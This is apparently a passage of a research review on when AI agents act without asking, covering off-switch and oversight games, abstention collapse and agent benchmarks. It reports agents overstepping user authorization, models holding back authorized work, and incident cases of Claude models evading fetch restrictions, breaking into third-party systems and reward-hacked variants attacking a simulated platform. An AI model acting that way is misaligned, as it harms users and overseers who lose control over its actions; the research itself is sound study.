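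Three paired control runs used the same questions and random numbers but ignored the reward from the low-accuracy questions, while keeping their KL penalty. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three. This is good evidence that losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, on a fixed batch of questions, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 10⁻⁹. In the control, the reward gradient had size 108.

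The larger Qwen2.5-7B was more cautious before training, answering only about half of the questions it could get right. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it began answering again. The median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions that it could answer. Its control rose to 0.93 within ten steps. The late recovery agrees with the theory, but Che and colleagues ran this experiment only once.

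The evidence for the shift to a threshold of 0.50 is less direct. Che and colleagues tested it on real questions by training only a four-parameter gate attached to a model with fixed weights. When answers were rare enough that most groups had none, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 pushed the gate by nearly the same amount, as the theory predicts. They did not train a full model with normalization to see whether it would answer questions in the band between 0.50 and 0.82.

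All the full-model experiments used one family of models, short questions and a training mixture built to meet the first condition. The model also had to choose between answering and refusing at its first token. Che and colleagues did not test free-text refusals, where a model might reason for several sentences before deciding. Their proofs also leave out several features of practical training, such as limits on the size of each update. The experiments show that a correct reward can produce this collapse, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

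### Why some models did not collapse

TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, and *TIAR* both used the +1, 0, −1 reward without causing runaway abstention. Che and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't contradict their theory. Both methods set λ to 1, so the shift to a threshold of 0.50 changes nothing. Their training questions may also have been easy enough that answering everything did not lose points, especially when the model could consult documents.

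Wei and colleagues' test results only partly support the second reason. With documents, Llama 3.1 8B trained on a right-or-wrong reward got 60.3% of CRAG questions right and 39.5% wrong, so answering everything would have earned points. Without documents, it got more questions wrong than right, so answering everything would have lost points, yet the model trained with the three-valued reward answered more than half of the questions in that setting. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, something other than the first condition must have prevented the collapse.

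Gao and colleagues' runs on Natural Questions suggest that a model can sometimes learn fast enough to avoid the collapse. Before training, their Llama model got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong, so the first condition held. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised its accuracy above 50%, high enough to make answering everything worthwhile at λ = 1. A model can therefore improve until the condition no longer holds if it keeps answering for long enough, and KARL's first stage gives it time to do so. If it stops answering early, it gets too little feedback to improve. With the three-valued reward, the early loss of accuracy was less severe at batch sizes of 128 and 256 than at 64, where the model stopped answering altogether.

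## When an agent gains by acting without asking

An agent that asks permission may still get to do what it planned, unlike a model that says "I don't know". If the person approves, the work goes ahead, and if the person refuses, the agent avoids a mistake. Asking can therefore earn more reward than acting without asking or giving up, depending on how good the person's answers are and whether the reward accounts for the harm they prevent.

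### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximize the person's benefit but is unsure of U.

A competent person approves the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Without asking, the robot can only act if U is positive on average and otherwise switch off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from asking is therefore

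E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot believes that U could have either sign.

Suppose a coding agent believes that a deletion is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 5 = 4. Asking is worth 9 because the reviewer stops the harmful deletions, so asking gains 5 over acting. Chow's rule gives the same answer. If p is the chance that the action is good and each question reduces the payoff by c_r, asking beats acting when p is below 1 − c_r/50. In the original game c_r is 0, so the agent should ask whenever it has any doubt. If c_r is 1, it should ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.98 and drop the plan when p is below 0.10.

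Now suppose that the reviewer approves every good action but catches only 13.6% of bad ones, the rate in one study of reviewers. Asking is then worth 9 − 0.864 × 5 = 4.68, and the gain from asking falls to 0.68. With a charge of 1 for asking, its value drops to 3.68, so acting is better at 4. The agent should now ask only when p is between about 0.83 and 0.85. On these numbers, the agent is right not to ask at 0.9, because the burden of a question on the person exceeds the loss it prevents. Asking would become worthwhile again with a better reviewer or a less burdensome review.

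A reviewer can also refuse too much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs more often when less is at stake, and who approves with probability

1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 50, this person would catch 73% of the harmful deletions but also block 45% of the good ones. Asking would be worth 3.60, less than acting, even if questions were free. Their own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

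σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C),

where π(U) is the chance that the person approves, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random, like a lightning strike. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely approvals follow the action's value.

### Certainty and unrewarded harm

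If the agent is certain that the deletion is worth +10, acting and asking both earn 10, so neither is better. Any penalty for asking, or any chance of a mistaken refusal, then makes acting better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational.

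An incomplete reward has a similar effect, even when the agent is uncertain and the reviewer is perfect. The table shows what the agent would learn in the same example if training scored the harmful deletions in different ways.

| Score for a harmful deletion | Reward for acting | Reward for asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50, its true value | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| −50 if someone notices (one in three), otherwise +10 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
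| 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| +10, because nobody notices | 10 | 9 | −1 |

In the last row, a competent reviewer lowers the agent's reward by stopping deletions that would have scored as successes. Training would then teach the agent to avoid review even if there were no penalty for asking.

A designer might respond by making the agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this strengthens the incentive to wait but lowers the value of the agent's work, which is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from.

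### Objections to the Off-Switch Game

The guarantee depends on the agent's beliefs being roughly right. In the running example, an agent that wrongly puts the chance of a good deletion at 0.999 expects a gain of only 0.05 from asking, so a charge of 0.1 would stop it from asking, even though the true gain is still 5. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a first version of an advanced system may contain errors and should accept human redirection despite them. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, in which an agent works toward a person's goals while still learning what they are.) The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, *New paper*, suggests relying on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module.

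In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) question three other assumptions: that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational and that feedback is free. The first matters because switching an agent off ends its chances to learn and act. Suppose a refusal ends the session, the agent expects F points from later tasks, and the reviewer judges only the deletion. Asking earns 9 + 0.9F and acting earns 4 + F, so acting earns more once F is above 50. If a refusal cancels only that action, F doesn't affect which choice earns more.

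Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person is the only source of information about U in their game. An agent with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Many trained agents don't value learning in itself, because policy gradient doesn't calculate the value of information. They learn to ask only if asking earned more reward during training.

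An agent that has the right goal and a rational reviewer may still do best to act without asking when the agent and the reviewer each have information the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent with a program for deleting files. The reviewer's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the program works properly on only one of them. The reviewer knows which version the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the program needs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

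| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which gives the pair an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs programs for 1.0 without asking and waits only with programs for 2.0. Acting without asking is sensible here because running a program for 1.0 loses at most 1 point.

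The conflict would disappear if the agent could say, when it asked, which version the program needs. The person could then make every decision, and the average would be 2. Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best policy defer less often.

There are two main replies to these objections. One is to accept that deference has limits. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and others showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person's preferences can serve that person better than one that obeys every instruction. The other is to make deference a separate goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference ranked above a bounded task reward. The agent then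 has no reason to give up deference for task reward, however certain it is. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation when the agent has learned each objective with a small error. But a designer must still get the agent to learn those objectives, and the usual single reward would mix them together.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the problem to a series of decisions in which the person must also choose whether to pay attention. At each step, a trained agent that stays fixed proposes an action. An added policy chooses to *play*, which carries out the action, or to *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so safety depends on whether the agent asks.

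The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting without asking can't make the person worse off. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, so that whatever raises the agent's total also raises the person's. Without a shared reward, the game must be a *Markov potential game*, which means that when either player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as a single shared function, Φ. The person's value then equals Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy.

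The theorem also requires the *ask-burden assumption*, that this extra term does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. This assumption excludes cases where the person benefits from the questions themselves. In the proof, if the agent gains by switching to playing, Φ rises by the same amount. The person's value changes by the rise in Φ plus the change in the extra term. Neither is negative, so the person's value does not fall.

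A designer has to build in these conditions, which Overman and Bayati present as specifications for the interface. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent trained on task reward will meet them. It also measures the user's welfare by the reward the designer wrote. The theorem would therefore hold even if the agent and user shared the reward in the last row of the earlier table, where nobody notices harmful deletions. The agent would still learn not to ask, and the user would actually lose 5 points per deletion. In their experiments, the shared reward subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and another for asking or overseeing, so someone has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation.

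A weaker guarantee survives when the rewards differ. Suppose each player's reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. An agent that gains by playing can then lower the person's value by at most

4κ/(1 − γ).

In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, which limits the harm to 200. The penalty for an unsafe action is 50, so the guarantee allows harm equal to four unsafe actions. They also show that if the agent's and the person's total values never differ by more than δ, the person must benefit whenever the agent gains more than 2δ by acting without asking.

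#### When neither side starts checking

Overman and Bayati prove that, if any safe pair of policies exists, there is a safe pair that uses the least oversight and that neither player can improve on alone without making it unsafe. Training isn't guaranteed to find that pair. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to give smart-lock access to everyone invited by email to a party. The agent may misread the guest list, with an 80% chance of harm worth −40 points. Asking and overseeing each subtract 3 points, and a check always prevents the harm. The shared reward for this decision alone is as follows.

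| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −32 | −35 |
| Agent asks | −35 | −6 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the person to oversee. But if the agent acts without asking and the person trusts it without checking, neither can gain by changing alone, because asking and overseeing achieve nothing unless both happen. Training in these games leads to a stable pair of policies, which could be this worse one.

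Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, finds a related failure when the agent has evidence of danger that the person can't see. A warehouse robot's sensors detect a partly collapsed shelf bracket, which means a fast grab at an item will probably topple the stack. The grab is worth −840 if the bracket is damaged and +430 if it is sound. The operator puts the chance of damage at 0.30, which makes the grab worth +49 on average, so she would approve it even if the robot asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead.

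The failure disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. She then infers from the question that the bracket is damaged, and stops the plan. Tong recommends interfaces that make questions credible, or scarce enough to be informative. If an agent asks about every routine command, its questions are weak evidence of danger. Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask, though, while a real agent with the same evidence could often drop the plan.

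#### Experiments with shared rewards

In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid of 10 by 12 squares, then put lava in three places on its usual route. The overseer knew which moves were safe but not the way to the goal, so it replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing both fell from about 50% to 28.2% of steps. When the agent instead lost 0.05 points for asking and the overseer lost 0.5 for overseeing, the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the overseer checked on about 32%, again with no violations.

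The second experiment adapts 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for agents that use tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a sequence of safe and risky steps with probabilities and penalties. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one as the agent and the other as the overseer, on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. In the smart-lock scenario, never checking loses 32 points on average and checking every step loses about 18. Checking only the two risky steps earns between 10 and 13. (Overman and Bayati give about 21, but that counts only 6 points for two checks that cost 6 each.)

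After training, across ten runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked at 99.8% and 2.7%. Before training, both rates were about 85% at risky steps and between 40% and 50% at safe ones. The high rates at risky steps were perhaps due to the prompts, which told the models to ask or check when an action could be risky. Training therefore mostly removed needless questions and checks, and the models did not have to learn to check from scratch.

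No person took part in the experiment, and the overseer's checks always worked. If a check at the first smart-lock step caught only 13.6% of the harm, it would prevent an average loss of 4.4 points but incur a 6-point penalty, so the best pair of policies would skip it. The experiment is good evidence that two models can learn to coordinate when the reward includes the harm. It doesn't show whether an agent would keep asking a tired or hurried person.

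### Help requests under a budget

Min and colleagues study a helper that requests assistance for a small model doing household tasks, and explain why it is hard to turn a limit on requests into a reward. The agent uses up its requests early if the reward favours asking too strongly, and stops asking if the reward favours it too weakly. Finding a penalty for each request that fits the limit would normally mean training an agent at each candidate penalty and counting its requests.

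Min and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance of success from each point in a task, and requested help whenever the estimate fell below a fixed threshold. The estimates predicted well whether a whole task would fail, but they worked badly for deciding when to ask for help on a single step. Help raised the estimate above the threshold, so the small model took over again, soon got into difficulty and needed more help. On the harder tasks, this method succeeded 42.5% of the time with 1.0 request per task, while asking at random succeeded 47.5% of the time with 1.1 requests.

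Their solution accounts for what happens after each request. They recorded how training tasks unfolded with help arriving at random points, then used the records to calculate the best policy for any price r. Roughly, the agent should ask when

(extra chance of success)/(extra requests used) > r.

The calculation takes minutes and also predicts how many requests the policy will make, so a designer can adjust r until the prediction fits the budget. The helper learns to copy the policy only after r is set.

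At the middle penalty per request, Min and colleagues predicted 0.8 requests per task and observed 1.0, with the 62.5% success rate reported earlier. Getting help at every step raised the success rate to 67.5% but used 7.8 requests per task. The prediction was much worse at the lowest penalty, where the helper made 2.2 requests per task instead of the predicted 1.1. A team with a strict limit on reviewers' time would therefore need to check actual usage as well as the prediction.

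### Requests that came after the mistake

An agent can also ask too late because nothing in its internal state marks the situation as unusual. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training, but it could be anywhere in the test levels. There, the agent often jumped over the coin and kept running right. It had learned a goal that matched the real one only in training, a failure known as *goal misgeneralization*.

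Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, what to do next. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities the agent gave its possible actions, such as the probability of its top choice. For each measure, the agent requested help when the value crossed a threshold set from the training levels. Help improved results even when requests were rare. But the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and few when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

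Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector to look for unfamiliar scenes. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the raw image. Yet asking at random moments did about as well as this method, and clearly better than the five uncertainty measures. Random requests probably helped because some came early, before the agent had missed the coin. They compared methods that asked equally often because the reward did not include a penalty for asking.

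To find out what the agent's internal state contained, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The policy given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. The researchers infer that the agent did not represent the coin at all. During training it could earn the reward by running right, so it didn't need to learn what the coin looked like.

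This is the certainty problem from the Off-Switch Game in a trained agent. The agent's uncertainty was low when a question would have been most useful, and reducing the penalty for asking would not have changed that. A threshold strict enough to catch the mistake would have produced many needless requests elsewhere. The evidence comes from one game and one training algorithm, and an agent that represented its surroundings in more detail might notice a misplaced coin. But a coding agent trained only to pass tests could have a similar gap if its training never gave it a reason to track whose branches it was deleting.

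## How often AI agents act when they should ask

Researchers need a standard for when an agent should ask before they can count how often it acts instead. Some use the expected-cost rule, and others use human judgment or the limits of the user's instructions. Their results range from agents that ask far too little to models that hold back more than a quarter of authorized work. The tests also differ, since some have the model do the work and others only have it judge an action that someone else proposes.

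### Thresholds inferred from models' choices

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju applied the expected-cost rule to eight models from four families. In the main tasks, a model predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, or which of two films a user would prefer. Each case came with a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most conditions had 250 cases.

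To find a model's implicit threshold, they fitted a straight line to its escalation rates at different hinted accuracies and took the point where the line crossed 50%. The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line never falls to 50%, so by this estimate the model would escalate most cases even if the hint promised perfect accuracy. (The paper's introduction links a low threshold with a preference for escalating, which is backwards; its results section has it right.)

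Models from the same family differed widely, and size didn't predict which was more cautious. Qwen3.5-9B had a threshold of 56% and a much larger Qwen model had one of 81%, but in the GPT-5 family the smaller model was more cautious. GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%, which means it acted as if an error were 11 times as bad as a review, while GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about twice as bad.

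The prompts in these trials did not specify how bad an error is relative to a review, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. If an error is as bad as four reviews, τ* is 0.75, and two of the eight models ask too rarely while six ask too often. If an error is as bad as nine reviews, four ask too rarely and four too often.

Without the hint, the models' escalation rates implied that they overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in a model's average. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one condition on toxic comments. Overconfident models were not always the quickest to act, since Mixtral 8x7B had the highest implied accuracy of the eight models, at 97%, and also one of the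 highest thresholds for acting.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to change the thresholds of two models by telling them that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, letting them reason longer, or doing both. The table shows how often each model made the choice that minimizes expected cost.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
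| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but it also made the model more likely to act, and its escalation decisions did not improve. The better predictions may have justified some of the extra actions, but the score would not reflect this because it uses the accuracy stated in the hint instead of the model's actual accuracy. The runs with reasoning also had only 50 cases per condition. Fine-tuning improved Qwen's escalation decisions far more than any prompt did, but the fine-tuned model was given both the accuracy and the costs, which deployed agents seldom have.

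### Permission and missing facts

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared models with human annotators. Each of its 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. An agent that finds two files called final_report.pdf needs to know which one the user means. An agent that already knows which file to delete may still need permission to delete it permanently. It might find a missing fact by itself, but only the user can grant permission.

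Most scenarios come in matched pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or who will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. One version of the action moves a thumbnail image to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, and the other deletes it permanently.

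Three computer-science students labelled the 156 scenarios. All three agreed on only 79, though at least two agreed on 149. On whether to act at all, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 149 scenarios with a majority, the majority wanted the agent to act in 69, ask permission in 71, request a fact in eight and refuse in one. These labels are therefore a loose standard, and a model that departs from them is not always wrong.

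Ten models judged every scenario five times, which gave 7,800 responses. The table shows half of them.

| Model | Acts when annotators would not | Holds back when annotators would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The ten models differ mainly in how often they act when they should ask. That rate varied by almost 39 percentage points across the models, while the other rate varied by less than 10.

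Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looks best by this measure, and it also agreed with the annotators most often. Yet it acted just as often when only the stakes changed, so in effect it used the same threshold for minor and serious errors. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that checks for risky words to show how little agreement with the annotators can mean. The rule agreed with them more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

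Other models did respond to the stakes, and all ten acted less often when the action could not be undone, by 17 to 63 percentage points. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else. The user's request had the largest effect. When the user had asked for something narrower, such as a review of calendar conflicts instead of a change to the calendar, the models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. The annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, so the models treated narrower requests more strictly than people did.

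#### Judging an action and carrying it out

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and a built-in way to ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of its runs with tools. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

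The experiment can't identify the cause, because the tasks didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, and they required a different form of response. Wording matters even when a model only judges. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting varied by up to 52.5 points across five equivalent wordings of the question, though Claude Opus 4.8's varied by only 4.2. A firm that tests an agent by asking whether it would seek approval could therefore badly overestimate how often it will.

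The errors arise when the user has not said where the agent's authority ends, and an inability to follow rules doesn't explain them. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time. They also chose correctly at all 17 decision points in retail tasks with working tools.

### Actions outside the user's authority

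Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, looked only at what agents did. They turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, and the agent publishes the user's code there in a reply. Every task could be completed without overstepping, and a simulated user answered whenever the agent got in touch. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent), for 6,864 runs in total.

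Agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. A language model made these judgments, and a human annotator who checked 100 of them agreed with 97. Agents overstepped about as often in the runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as they did overall.

Each task in Zhang and colleagues' study was built around a known way of overstepping and puts pressure on the agent to do it, so the results don't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one. The rate in everyday work could be much lower. On the other hand, the judge looked only for the oversteps listed for each task, so the count misses any others.

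When Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 tasks three times with each agent, 24.3% of task-agent pairs produced at least one overstep. If every run had the same independent 19% chance of an overstep, the figure would be about 47%. The oversteps therefore cluster in particular tasks or agents.

#### Pressures that raised the rate

Zhang and colleagues distinguish 14 kinds of pressure. Some come from the user, such as a vague instruction or an expired one that still seems to apply. Others come from the surroundings: a similar item next to the right one, an authorized route that takes more steps than a shortcut, or a person without authority who makes the forbidden action sound reasonable. Two are malicious: planted commands and forged approvals. In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure, and all four models overstepped more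 often under ordinary pressure. Zhang and colleagues give no separate rates for the 14 kinds, so the comparison doesn't show which ordinary pressures led to most of the overstepping.

Higher stakes made little difference. In 91 other pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could be chance. If the agents' thresholds rose with the harm an error could do, the gap should have been much larger. More reasoning effort did not reduce overstepping overall either. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less with it (13.9% of runs, down from 17.0%), but Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6%, up from 16.2%).

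Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it could still reflect the kind of task in which agents tend to ask. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both an overstep and a question to the user, the agent first asked after its first overstep, too late to prevent it. Trinh and colleagues' game-playing agent also asked for help too late, after it had passed the coin.

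### Models that hold back too much

In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) report nearly the opposite result. They gave models 106 descriptions of workplace actions, five times each, and had them allow each action or hold it for review. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models held 28.1% of authorized actions and allowed only 1.0% of unsafe ones. They made 471 needless holds and 15 unsafe approvals in total. The needless holds are the larger burden unless one unsafe approval is worse than about 30 needless reviews.

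Many scenarios are based on well-known scandals, and some reverse the evidence. In one, which resembles the controversy over alleged bias in Apple Card limits, an agent proposes raising a customer's credit limit after signed fairness checks have cleared the decision. All 30 combinations still held the action. Serdar and Mertayak wrote the labels themselves, but the imbalance grew when they used the majority view of three other raters instead, with 41.1% of authorized actions held and 0.36% of unsafe ones allowed.

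These scenarios are meant to include enough evidence to settle whether the action is allowed, while Pochampally's scenarios leave the user's wishes open. The models also only judged the actions, and Pochampally's results suggest that models are more cautious when judging actions than when they have work to finish. Serdar and Mertayak add that they did not check whether the authorized cases were harder to judge than the unsafe ones.

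### Agents in ordinary use

Benchmarks concentrate on difficult decisions, so their rates don't apply to everyday work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from real use of the coding agent Claude Code and of the company's models through its API, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the stops Claude initiated were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a request, 12% to get missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval or confirmation. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

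That pattern suggests that Claude tends to ask more questions when tasks are harder, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The data don't include cases in which Claude should have asked but didn't, so they don't show how often that happened. The 11% is also hard to interpret, because Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, which gave Claude less reason to ask.

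Many users turn that protection off. New users let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still watching. But an interruption may come too late to stop an irreversible action. Claude classified only about 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls as irreversible, so an agent could handle most of these badly without much effect on its average record.

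A later report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes individual cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. The link-shortening cases are a mild example of an agent changing the form of an action so that a restriction no longer catches it. The report groups the cases by type and gives no rate, so it shows that such actions happen but not how often.

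### Evidence that training is the cause

A model could ask too rarely because of its reward, but also because of its pretraining data, its instructions or the way a test presents the choice. None of the measurements above can separate these causes. Separating them takes an experiment in which researchers change the training and hold the rest fixed.

Such experiments exist for abstention. In one, Wei and colleagues' Llama model stopped abstaining when trained with a right-or-wrong reward. For agents, Overman and Bayati's experiments and *HiL-Bench* show that reinforcement learning can change when a model asks, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuning shows that training can correct a poor threshold. These results make it plausible that task reward has made commercial agents ask too little, but none of them comes from testing a commercial agent's training.

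Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about a commercial model. It examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts described exercises without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software.

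Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model earned reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that removing those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

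Anthropic penalized a leading model for asking questions, and the model went on to act recklessly. But certain tasks were also missing, and Anthropic attributes the harm to their absence rather than to the penalty. It does not report how often either version of the model asked before acting.

Anthropic ran a follow-up experiment that better isolates the effect of the training tasks. It took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider set of such tasks. It then scored how far each version explained away inconvenient evidence in simulated tests, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the copy with the extra tasks averaged 2.8. This is fairly good evidence that adding the right tasks improves behavior. The released model also scored better than the midway copy, which is evidence against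 the idea that more reinforcement learning always makes a model worse. During Mythos 5's training, the share of episodes with milder reasoning of this kind also fell, from 3.4% early on to 2.0% late.

Anthropic found no single root cause for this biased reasoning. It suspects that *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its training tasks to earn reward, is the main reason some models try to break out of restricted environments more often than others. To study the effects of reward hacking, the company had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged it. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models ever did. A flawed reward can therefore teach a model to cross boundaries, but it is still unknown how much of the behavior of released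 models comes from this.

Some of the failures had causes outside the reward. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When Anthropic reran key moments, the model's reasoning included questions about who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. It engaged with the site in about 69% of reruns. That fell to 23% when researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firmer note from the operator. Like the models in Pochampally's tests with written policies, it mostly stayed within a limit once someone had stated it.

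In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the abort command didn't work because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system.

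## What a system learns from reviews, overrides and their absence

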